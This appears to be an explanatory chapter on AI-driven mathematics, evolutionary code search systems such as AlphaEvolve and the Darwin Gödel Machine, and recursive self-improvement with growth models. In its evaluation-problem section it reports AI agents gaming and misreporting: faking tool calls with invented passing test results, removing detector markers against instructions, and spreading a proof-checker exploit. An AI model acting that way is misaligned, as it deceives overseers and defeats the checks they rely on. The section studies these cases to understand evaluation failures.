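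The claims of 2026 are far more substantial. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 8, 2026) presents a proof from an internal model that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years and carries a million-dollar prize. Genewein and colleagues specify that the proof concerns the forced version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalizing and verifying it took 17 more. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

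This result has the best outside support. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but have learned little from its 166 dense pages. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Human mathematicians were already close to a solution, and Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist like Maynard, said everyone agreed that this would be the next of the prize problems to be solved.

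On October 6, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published the results it judged significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. The Riemann result did not come from the standard procedure, and people edited its write-up for readability, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

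Much less of this collection has been checked. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. A Lean proof makes a logical error very unlikely, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and Lean can't check whether a result is new or important. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative said the company had published about half the results without full verification. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The independent group of mathematicians that advised on the release has not endorsed the results, and outside experts have not confirmed the most famous claims.

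Even if many of the unchecked proofs fail, the Navier–Stokes proof alone is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only repeat what humans have already worked out. But it doesn't refute Lerchner or Zahavy. People had already stated the problem precisely using existing concepts, and the model's task was to deduce a proof, which is the part Zahavy expected AI to master, whereas Einstein had to find the concepts as well. A better sign that AI has overcome this barrier would be mathematicians using a new definition from one of these manuscripts in their own work. It will take them months or years of reading to find out whether the manuscripts contain one.

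## Evolving programs with a language model: AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

A language model can also help to find new mathematics without further training. Researchers use it in an evolutionary search, where it mutates programs by rewriting them and separate code scores the results. Before this, researchers had spent decades evolving neural networks directly, with much less success on large ones.

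### Evolving the network itself

Neuroevolution uses evolutionary algorithms to produce neural networks. Some methods keep the wiring fixed and evolve only the weights. NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, evolves both the wiring and the weights. It starts with tiny networks and adds units and connections by mutation. A new connection often makes a network worse until the surrounding weights have adjusted, so NEAT groups similar networks into species and protects new designs from immediate competition with the best old ones.

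Joel Lehman and Stanley later proposed novelty search, which ignores the goal and keeps the candidates whose behavior differs most from what came before. If a robot has to escape a maze, for example, a search that rewards it for getting close to the exit can get stuck in a nearby dead end, because the way out first leads away from the exit. Novelty search stops rewarding the dead end once the robot has been there. But new behaviors usually far outnumber useful ones, so searching a large space for novelty alone can waste a lot of time.

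In 2019 Jeff Clune turned these ideas into a plan for building general intelligence, which he called AI-generating algorithms. Today people design a network's architecture, learning algorithm and training tasks. Clune wanted a search to find all three. He thought this might get to general AI sooner than building the parts by hand, though he expected it to need a lot of computation.

Network size is the main obstacle to evolving weights by random mutation. In 2017, researchers at Uber evolved networks with about four million weights that played Atari games roughly as well as networks trained by leading gradient-based methods. GPT-3 has more than 40,000 times as many weights. Random mutation is already inefficient with a million weights, and with a billion, only about 1/30,000 of a typical mutation's length lies along the direction that reduces error fastest. Each mutation also requires a full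 test of the network.

Evolution strategies waste less of this effort. They make copies of a network, add different random noise to each copy's weights, and score them all. They then move the original weights toward the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly, so the bad copies are useful too. The comparison of w = 1.3 with w = 1.5 did the same for a single weight. With 30 copies and a billion weights, though, only about 1/6,000 of the resulting step lies along the true slope, so one would expect the method to fail on a language model.

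In 2025, Qiu and colleagues used an evolution strategy to fine-tune all the weights of models with billions of parameters, testing only about 30 altered copies at a time. They reported better results than standard RL methods on a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. This probably worked because pretraining had already brought the models close to many good solutions, so the search didn't have to find one particular direction. The method also doesn't have to work out which of thousands of tokens deserved the reward, as RL does, because it scores the whole answer and attributes the score to one change in the weights. It doesn't need backpropagation either, which saves memory.

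A later, less favorable comparison, *Evolutionary Strategies Lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), found that evolution strategies came close to RL on mathematics and reasoning with a similar amount of compute, but the models lost more of their earlier abilities. Evolution strategies therefore seem much more plausible as an alternative to RL for fine-tuning than as a replacement for gradient descent in pretraining.

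### How AlphaEvolve works

Evolving programs instead of weights makes the search space much smaller, since a useful program may be only a hundred lines long. But a random change to the program's text would almost always break it. Many of a language model's changes at least run, and some are sensible ideas, because the model was trained on a vast amount of code.

Google DeepMind used this approach in FunSearch, which it described in *Nature* in January 2024, and in a more general system, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. The user has to supply a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and returns a score. The starting program can be naive. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, describes the loop that follows:

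1. A database holds the programs found so far and their scores.
2. The system picks some of these programs as parents and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model reads the prompt and proposes a change to the code.
4. The system compiles the new program, runs it and passes the result to the evaluator.
5. If the program is correct and ranks high enough, it goes into the database, where it can become a parent.

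*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the generator can work on many candidates in parallel. The model's weights don't change, so AlphaEvolve stores all its progress on a problem in the database.

If the database kept only the highest scorers, it would soon fill up with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve uses two standard remedies. One is to run several separate populations, called islands, so that a program that takes over one island doesn't immediately take over the rest. The other, MAP-Elites, groups programs by some property other than their score, such as length, and keeps the best in each group. Suppose two programs of 200 lines score 90 and 88, and one of 20 lines scores 60. A database that kept only the top two scorers would keep both long programs. MAP-Elites would keep the better long program and the short one, in case the short one contains an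 idea that can still be improved.

### Matrix multiplication and other results

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computation in a neural network. The standard method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, plus some extra additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks, and then to each product of blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), 49 remained the general record until AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

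Saving one multiplication out of 49 compounds when the method is applied to blocks within blocks. A 4,096×4,096 matrix has six levels of 4×4 blocks, so the number of multiplications falls from 49⁶, or 13.8 billion, to 48⁶, or 12.2 billion, a saving of about 12%. For an n×n matrix, the number of operations grows roughly as n^2.792, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's method. This doesn't mean that AI chips can now run 12% faster, because the count includes only multiplications, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three multiplications of ordinary ones. It is still an improvement on a problem that mathematicians had studied for 56 years.

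Google DeepMind also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in analysis, combinatorics, number theory and geometry. It reported that the system matched the best known result on about three-quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth. The goal in many of these problems is to find a construction, such as the best arrangement of points by some measure. These problems suit AlphaEvolve because anyone can check even a hard-to-find construction by computing its score, which is not possible with an explanation.

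The applications in computing have the same property. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, lists data-center scheduling, faster code for matrix multiplication, circuit design and improvements to compiler-generated code. Google said in 2025 that its new data-center scheduling rule recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity. Outsiders can't check this figure, but it is at least plausible, since such a rule can be tested on records of past workloads before anyone uses it.

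### Outside use and the results of 2026

People outside DeepMind have found AlphaEvolve useful, but it takes care to use. In *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026), mathematicians asked it to find as many ways as possible of dividing certain ordered structures into symmetric chains. It produced data that supported their conjectures, but an earlier paper already had better bounds for one of the two families of structures. The test was not really fair, because they let AlphaEvolve run for two minutes at most and had it write in Python, which is slow. Its results also seemed sensitive to the choice of scoring function.

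Choosing that function can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. Many details of what they wanted became clear only after they saw what the search did with their first attempt. The people who worked out how to score solutions therefore deserve some of the credit for AlphaEvolve's discoveries.

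The method doesn't seem to depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that can use freely available language models, and reports that the system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. CodeEvolve's developers couldn't run AlphaEvolve with the same budget, so the comparison isn't quite head-to-head, but it suggests that other groups can reproduce much of what AlphaEvolve does.

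DeepMind returned to matrix multiplication in 2026 with a more theoretical goal. The number of operations needed to multiply two very large n×n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and nobody knows the true value of ω. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the best upper bound:

| Year | Upper bound on ω | Improvement |
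|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.371866 | |
| 2024 | 2.371552 | 0.000314 |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | 0.000213 |
| 2026 | 2.371177 | 0.000162 |

Mathematicians had already shown that every valid solution to a certain optimization problem gives an upper bound on ω. Dupont and colleagues first rewrote the problem so that AI hardware could handle a larger version of it, with about seven million adjustable numbers instead of 25,000, and solved it by gradient descent. These steps produced 60% of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve then produced the other 40% by improving the optimization program.

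The result has no practical value. Even for matrices with a million rows, the change in the exponent would reduce the number of operations by only about 0.2%, and methods of this kind have such large overheads that nobody uses them. The result is more informative as an example of how people and these systems work together. Mathematicians supplied the theory, researchers found a better way to pose the problem, gradient descent did most of the search, and a language model improved the code. The evaluator was also nearly ideal, because a theorem guarantees that a lower score is a real improvement if the arithmetic is right. Dupont and colleagues rigorously certified the final bound.

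### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it. A more ambitious idea is to have a program improve itself, including its ability to make further improvements. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. No realistic AI system could produce such proofs. For example, whether a new tool helps an agent depends on the model and the task, and the only way to find out is to try it.

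Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced proof with testing. They started with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a small Python program that gave the model just two tools. One tool ran commands, and the other viewed and edited files but could edit a file only by replacing all of it.

In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and the agent reads the logs of its failures on coding tasks. A language model uses the logs to propose a new feature, which the agent adds to its own code to create a new agent. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and gives the most promising agents a longer test. Any agent that still works and can edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

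The choice of parent favors agents with high scores and few children. In a simplified version, an agent's chance of being picked is proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has nine children gets a weight of 0.5/10 = 0.05, and an agent that scores 30% and has one child gets 0.3/2 = 0.15. The weaker agent is three times as likely to be picked because the search has tried fewer modified versions of it.

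Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent tries to fix problems in real software projects, and in Polyglot, it tries to solve programming exercises in several languages. After the search finished, they also switched the agents to newer or different models.

| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the model used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
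| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The gains are too large to be noise, but they are smaller on tasks the search never saw, as the two Polyglot rows show. This is because an agent can get the top score partly through luck or because it happens to suit the tasks used in the search.

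The model's weights stayed the same throughout the search, so all the improvement came from the program around it. For example, the evolved agents could view a file by line number and replace a single piece of text, and they made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best. In the starting agent, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the older model, but in the evolved agent it solved three times as many tasks. The starting agent must have been limiting it badly. The Darwin Gödel Machine removed obstacles that kept the model from using abilities it already had, which is valuable, but the number of such obstacles is limited.

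Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits what their system can achieve. They would like a later version to rewrite its own training code and produce a new model, but they left this out because of the cost. Even without it, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The best agent was comparable to the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the benchmark's developers had checked, but it performed worse than the best closed-source agents.

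Two ablation experiments each removed one part of the Darwin Gödel Machine to see what it contributed. In the first, the starting agent, rather than the evolved agents, made all the changes. Scores rose early on and then leveled off. This supports the claim that the agents got better at improving agents, at least in coding, where improving an agent is itself a coding task. The second removed the archive, so each new agent had to build on the latest one. This version made very little progress on SWE-bench, because one bad change harmed every agent after it. The ancestry of the best agent shows why an archive helps. Two of its ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

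### Hyperagents and the Red Queen Gödel Machine

An agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing its own code, but one that gets better at another task, such as writing poetry, does not. The Darwin Gödel Machine also had a fixed, handwritten procedure for deciding what to improve next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure part of the code that the agent can change. Each agent has a part that does the task and a part that proposes changes, and the second part can rewrite both.

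They tried this on two tasks outside coding: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the agents designed rewards for walking. The robot results come from a final test on a task they hadn't practiced, designing a reward that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The scores are medians over five runs.

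| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 exaggerates the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and random guessing in the right format would get half of the decisions right. The system scored higher than the version adapted by hand, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that the system did about as well as that version without needing people to customize it.

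Hyperagents also provide some evidence that skill at self-improvement can transfer. The agents developed general aids such as a memory that persists between rounds and a record of which changes had helped. When Zhang and colleagues moved agents from these two tasks to a third, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, the agents produced better graders within 50 rounds, while the original improver made little or no progress. A further test showed that nearly all the benefit came from the part that proposes changes. Zhang and colleagues say these results do not establish unbounded or accelerating improvement.

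In all these systems the evaluator stays the same while the agents change. In nature, a species has to keep adapting because its predators and rivals evolve too. Biologists call this idea the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) applies it by evolving the evaluators along with the agents.

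Letting the evaluators change freely would make the scores meaningless, so the search runs in stages. Within each stage, one evaluator, such as an AI code reviewer, scores every agent while rival evaluators evolve. At the end of the stage, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as code changes that people accepted or rejected. After a replacement, the system erases all scores that depended on the old evaluator. It can also collect work that the old evaluator wrongly accepted and favor new evaluators that reject it.

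On DeepSWE, a newer software benchmark, Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a search that used only a fixed evaluator. Both used GPT-6 Astra, and the table also gives that model's scores in a simple standard agent. "Effort" is how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Effort | GPT-6 Astra alone | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
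| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The evolving evaluator scores higher than the plain model at every effort level, but its lead shrinks from 13 points at low effort to less than 3 at high effort. Letting the model think longer gave much of the same improvement as evolution. In 2025 the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points on SWE-bench with a much weaker model and a very basic starting agent. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is imprecise, but it fits a remark in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that better models can work with simpler programs around them.

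### Whether the search is open-ended

Biological evolution has produced new kinds of organism for billions of years. Researchers who want AI to keep producing new things in a similar way call this property open-endedness, and Edward Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that it is essential for superhuman intelligence. In their definition, which Zhang and colleagues also cite, a system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable from an observer's point of view. A clock doesn't qualify because it soon stops being novel, nor does random static, which never repeats itself but contains nothing to learn. The history of science does qualify, because each generation finds things that its predecessors couldn't have predicted and its successors can learn.

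The argument is that an AI that went beyond human knowledge would have to produce things people hadn't thought of. If people could learn nothing from these things, they couldn't tell them from nonsense. So a system that is recognizably superhuman across many fields has to keep producing new things that people can learn from. A network trained once on a fixed collection of text won't do this forever, because an observer who studied it long enough would stop being surprised.

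This seems right, but it follows largely from the definition. It describes what a superintelligence would do without showing that evolution is the way to build one. AlphaZero used self-play and gradient descent, and it kept finding moves that surprised experts and that they could learn from. Someone who expects larger networks and RL to be enough could accept everything Hughes and colleagues say and expect such a system to be open-ended too.

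The systems above are also probably not open-ended in this sense. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers call its exploration open-ended because it keeps an archive of agents and doesn't always build on the best one. But its tasks are fixed, so if an agent solved them all, the search would have nothing left to select for. Zhang and colleagues suggest evolving the tasks as well, and say that a truly open-ended process wouldn't have a single objective. *Hyperagents* also uses fixed tasks and frozen models and, in its main experiments, a fixed rule for choosing parents. AlphaEvolve stops when it reaches a preset score or when people step in. The Red Queen Gödel Machine comes closest to being open-ended, but it still depends on a fixed set of answers to decide which evaluator is better.

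These are early systems, and their developers fixed some parts on purpose, to save money or to make the experiments interpretable. The rule for choosing parents is one such part, and an agent could edit it because it is only code. The score is harder to hand over to an agent, because nobody knows how to write a program that recognizes important new ideas in general. Without such a program, an open-ended search has no way to distinguish progress from mere variety.

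### The evaluation problem

Even a search with a narrow goal needs a score that measures the right thing. A strong search finds whatever scores highest, including candidates that score well only because of a flaw in the evaluator. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits such a flaw and gets a perfect score. A search that tries ten candidates has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a search that tries 100,000 will find about ten, all ranked above those that don't exploit the flaw. More computation makes this problem worse unless the evaluator also improves.

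Zhang and colleagues found that the language model in their Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes faked tool use when its input got very long. It wrote out a command and an invented result, for example that all the tests had passed, without running anything. They asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this. To detect fake tool use, they had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2.

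One agent reached 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting the invented results from the model's output. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers the detector relied on from the code, despite instructions not to change them. The detector therefore reported no invented tool results, though the model could still produce them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this sort of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

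People could catch this one by reading a few lines of code, but Genewein and colleagues worry about AI systems producing work that people can't judge, or can't judge quickly enough. They call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. Without a reliable measure of improvement, a self-improving system could stall or get steadily better at something nobody wanted. Tests already lose their usefulness quickly as models reach the top score, and nobody has designed a finite test of general superhuman intelligence, as opposed to skill at a list of separate tasks.

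They suggest two approaches. The first is to automate the making of tests. Two systems could compete in zero-sum games, or one could set problems for the other to solve. Such tests get harder as the systems improve and don't need a human judge. But winning a contest shows only that a system is good at that contest, and it isn't clear how to assemble a practical set of contests that would measure general intelligence. The second is to score systems on goals so broad, such as advancing science, that progress would require general intelligence. This is much closer to what people want, but discoveries are rare and take years to assess, so the feedback would be slow and noisy. An evolutionary search that needs thousands of scores could hardly use it. Neither approach ensures that the systems stay safe as they improve.

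Evolving the evaluators, as Iacob and colleagues do, is a partial answer. It works best where judging work is easier than producing it and where people have already supplied correct judgments. In their experiments with AI-written research papers, the share that a panel of AI reviewers accepted rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. The papers got better at satisfying AI reviewers, but did not necessarily contain better science. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that checking evaluators against a fixed benchmark may limit how good the evaluators can become. They try to overcome this by training reviewers to reject AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. But in a field where no human can tell good work from bad, nobody could supply the correct judgments to start from.

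Genewein and colleagues also see some promise in having AI systems watch one another. They describe an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some of the other agents, unprompted, objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. The researchers who ran the experiment think it could have been contained if the objectors had been able to penalize the cheats or call in a human. But AI referees would themselves have to resist collusion and persuasion, and an agent under strong pressure to score well would have a strong incentive to look for referees that didn't.

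## AI systems that do AI research

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the program around a language model but did not change the model itself. AI companies want their systems to build the next model too, including designing networks, preparing data and running experiments. If each model is better at this work than the last, progress could accelerate in a process called recursive self-improvement.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) traces the best-known version of the idea to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Chalmers's amplification premise is a more careful version of the same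 step.

Good's machine had to beat humans at everything before the self-improvement loop could start. Companies now plan to start with less capable systems, handing over AI research to them one part at a time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for the end of that process, when a system can design and develop its own successor with no human help. The company says it hasn't reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

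Other people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, which has existed for years. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore avoid it and ask whether there is "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress gets faster as AI gets better, even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay the same. This is a different question from whether AI does all the research, because progress at a fully automated laboratory could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than its AI researchers improved.

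### Three ways for AI to improve AI

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three channels of recursive improvement and compare each with something that made humans more capable.

Better code and designs, including network architectures, training methods and chips, are the counterpart of genetic evolution. They determine how much ability a system can get from its data and computing power. AlphaEvolve's improvements to Google's own computing are one example. Human genes change over thousands of generations, whereas an AI system can edit its own code in minutes, so improvements of this kind could matter much more for AI than genetic evolution did in recent human history.

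Better data plays the role for AI that culture plays for humans. When a model produces a proof, a software tool or a set of notes, later models can use it without repeating the computation. Developers can also train the next model on it. AlphaZero became superhuman through better data alone, since its design stayed fixed while it learned from the results of its own searches.

The last channel is division of labor. Einstein could not have found general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, however many physics books he owned. Specialists use fewer resources to do the same work, and a group can use the freed resources to support more members and narrower specialties, which free up still more. Current AI systems specialize little. The "specialists" in a group of agents are usually the same general model with different instructions, and most of the gain comes from working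 in parallel. Genewein and colleagues think this channel could be either major or minor.

### Many cooperating copies

Even if individual AI systems stopped improving at human level, enough copies working together might still amount to a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the AI "population" could grow about 25-fold a year. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At 25-fold growth, those 30,000 agents would become 750,000 after one year and nearly 19 million after two.

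Copies of an AI system should also be easier to organize than people. Large human organizations need layers of managers because one person can talk to only a few others in a day, and information gets lost as it passes up through those layers. An AI manager could communicate with every member directly. Agents could also divide work through auctions and prices, as companies in a market do.

Some work can't be divided, however. If a tenth of a project must be done in sequence, a million copies finish it at most ten times as fast as one. Coordination also gets harder as a group grows. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might need to talk, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. Fast communication shortens each exchange, but someone still has to decide which exchanges are worthwhile.

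Lack of diversity may be the more serious limit. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and 50 copies try it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.5%. If all the copies share a mistaken assumption that rules out the solution, 50 attempts are no better than one. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they are likely to share many such assumptions. An argument that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others too, so errors can spread more easily through the group.

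Different instructions make copies of an AI model behave differently, and a company could also mix models from several developers. Nobody knows how much of the benefit of a varied human team these methods recover. Copies should do very well on problems that split into many separate parts with checkable answers, such as searching a large program for security flaws. A million copies seem much less likely to produce a new theory that one copy could never have thought of.

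### A simple growth model

Whether the whole loop speeds up or slows down depends on a race between two effects. Better AI adds research effort, but each discovery makes the next one harder. A small version of the models that economists use makes the race easy to follow. Let A be the level of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. Then

growth rate of A = c × (research effort)^p × A^(−q)

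The growth rate is proportional, such as 10% a month, and c is a constant. The exponent p determines how strongly the growth rate responds to effort, and q determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. With q = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research, so that effort is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(p−q), and the doubling time is proportional to A^(q−p). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(q−p) times as long as the one before. With q = 1, this factor is 2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87 for p = 1.2 and 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23 for p = 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take the following numbers of months.

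| Doubling | p = 1.2 | p = 1 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 5.2 | 6 | 7.4 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 6 | 13.8 |
| Tenth | 1.7 | 6 | 39 |
| All ten together | 35 | 60 | 182 |

Ten doublings, which multiply A by 1,024, take about three years in the first column and fifteen in the last. In the first column the doubling times shrink so fast that even infinitely many of them add up to only 46 months, at which point A would be infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, and it is where the word "singularity" comes from. No real system becomes infinite, so the model has to break down earlier, but we can't determine from the formula whether that happens after A has grown a millionfold or after it has merely tripled.

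It would also be hard to tell early on which column describes the real world. The first two doublings take 11.2 months with p = 1.2 and 13.4 months with p = 0.7, and measurements of AI progress are much too noisy to distinguish these reliably.

Growth accelerates whenever p is greater than q, even if p is below 1. A value above 1 may seem high, since twice as many researchers rarely get more than twice as much done. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last.

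### When computing power for experiments is fixed

Research takes chips as well as thinking, but the model includes only the thinking. Testing an idea about training usually means training a network on those chips, and better software doesn't produce more of them. Cunningham and colleagues quote an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and training runs other than the final training of its products.

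If thinking and experiments matter equally, effort can be modelled as the square root of their product. When AI software increases the thinking but the computing power for experiments stays fixed, effort grows only as fast as √A. Each doubling then takes 2^(q−p/2) times as long as the last. For p = 1.2 and q = 1, that is 2^0.4 ≈ 1.32, so a loop that was speeding up now slows down. To keep it accelerating, thinking would need a weight of more than 83% instead of 50%. In the worst case, every idea needs a set amount of experimenting and the chips are already fully in use, so more thinking adds nothing and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

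Better algorithms could get around this, because they also reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. If the number of useful experiments that fixed chips can run rises in proportion to A, the original result holds again. This only works if small experiments are a good guide to what happens in large models. Genewein and colleagues expect even very fast digital researchers to need to run ever larger experiments and wait for the results. Better researchers may also help by wasting fewer experiments on bad ideas.

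Economists have tried to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used changes in the relative prices of the two. If companies readily switch to whichever becomes cheaper, a shortage of chips should slow research less. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

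### How much of the research AI does now

AI systems have become good at the routine parts of research. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic reports that success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later.

Anthropic grades its AI research tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. The share of the company's AI research at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

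Anthropic compiled these figures by using its own models to rate Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Even a perfect index would measure how the work is divided, not the speed of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

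In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built its equivalent, an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose what to work on.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

It is harder to find out how much all this speeds up progress, because the evidence is inside the companies. From August to October 2026, Anthropic let researchers from METR examine its internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interview its staff. The researchers concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times.

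The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI (about 0.7 of the increase from 1 to 1.9), though with great uncertainty. Staff told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant and that it made few fully autonomous contributions.

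Employees gave much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight. Its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report had criticized such surveys for small samples and leading presentation, and noted that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

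Both figures could be roughly right. If half of a company's work goes 12 times as fast and the other half no faster, the whole goes 1.85 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes such a bottleneck, in which Claude writes so much code that human review has become the slowest step.

METR's estimate has several weaknesses. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which is where AI improves fastest, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would give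 other companies a road map, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR does not accept payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but it depends on the companies for access to their models.

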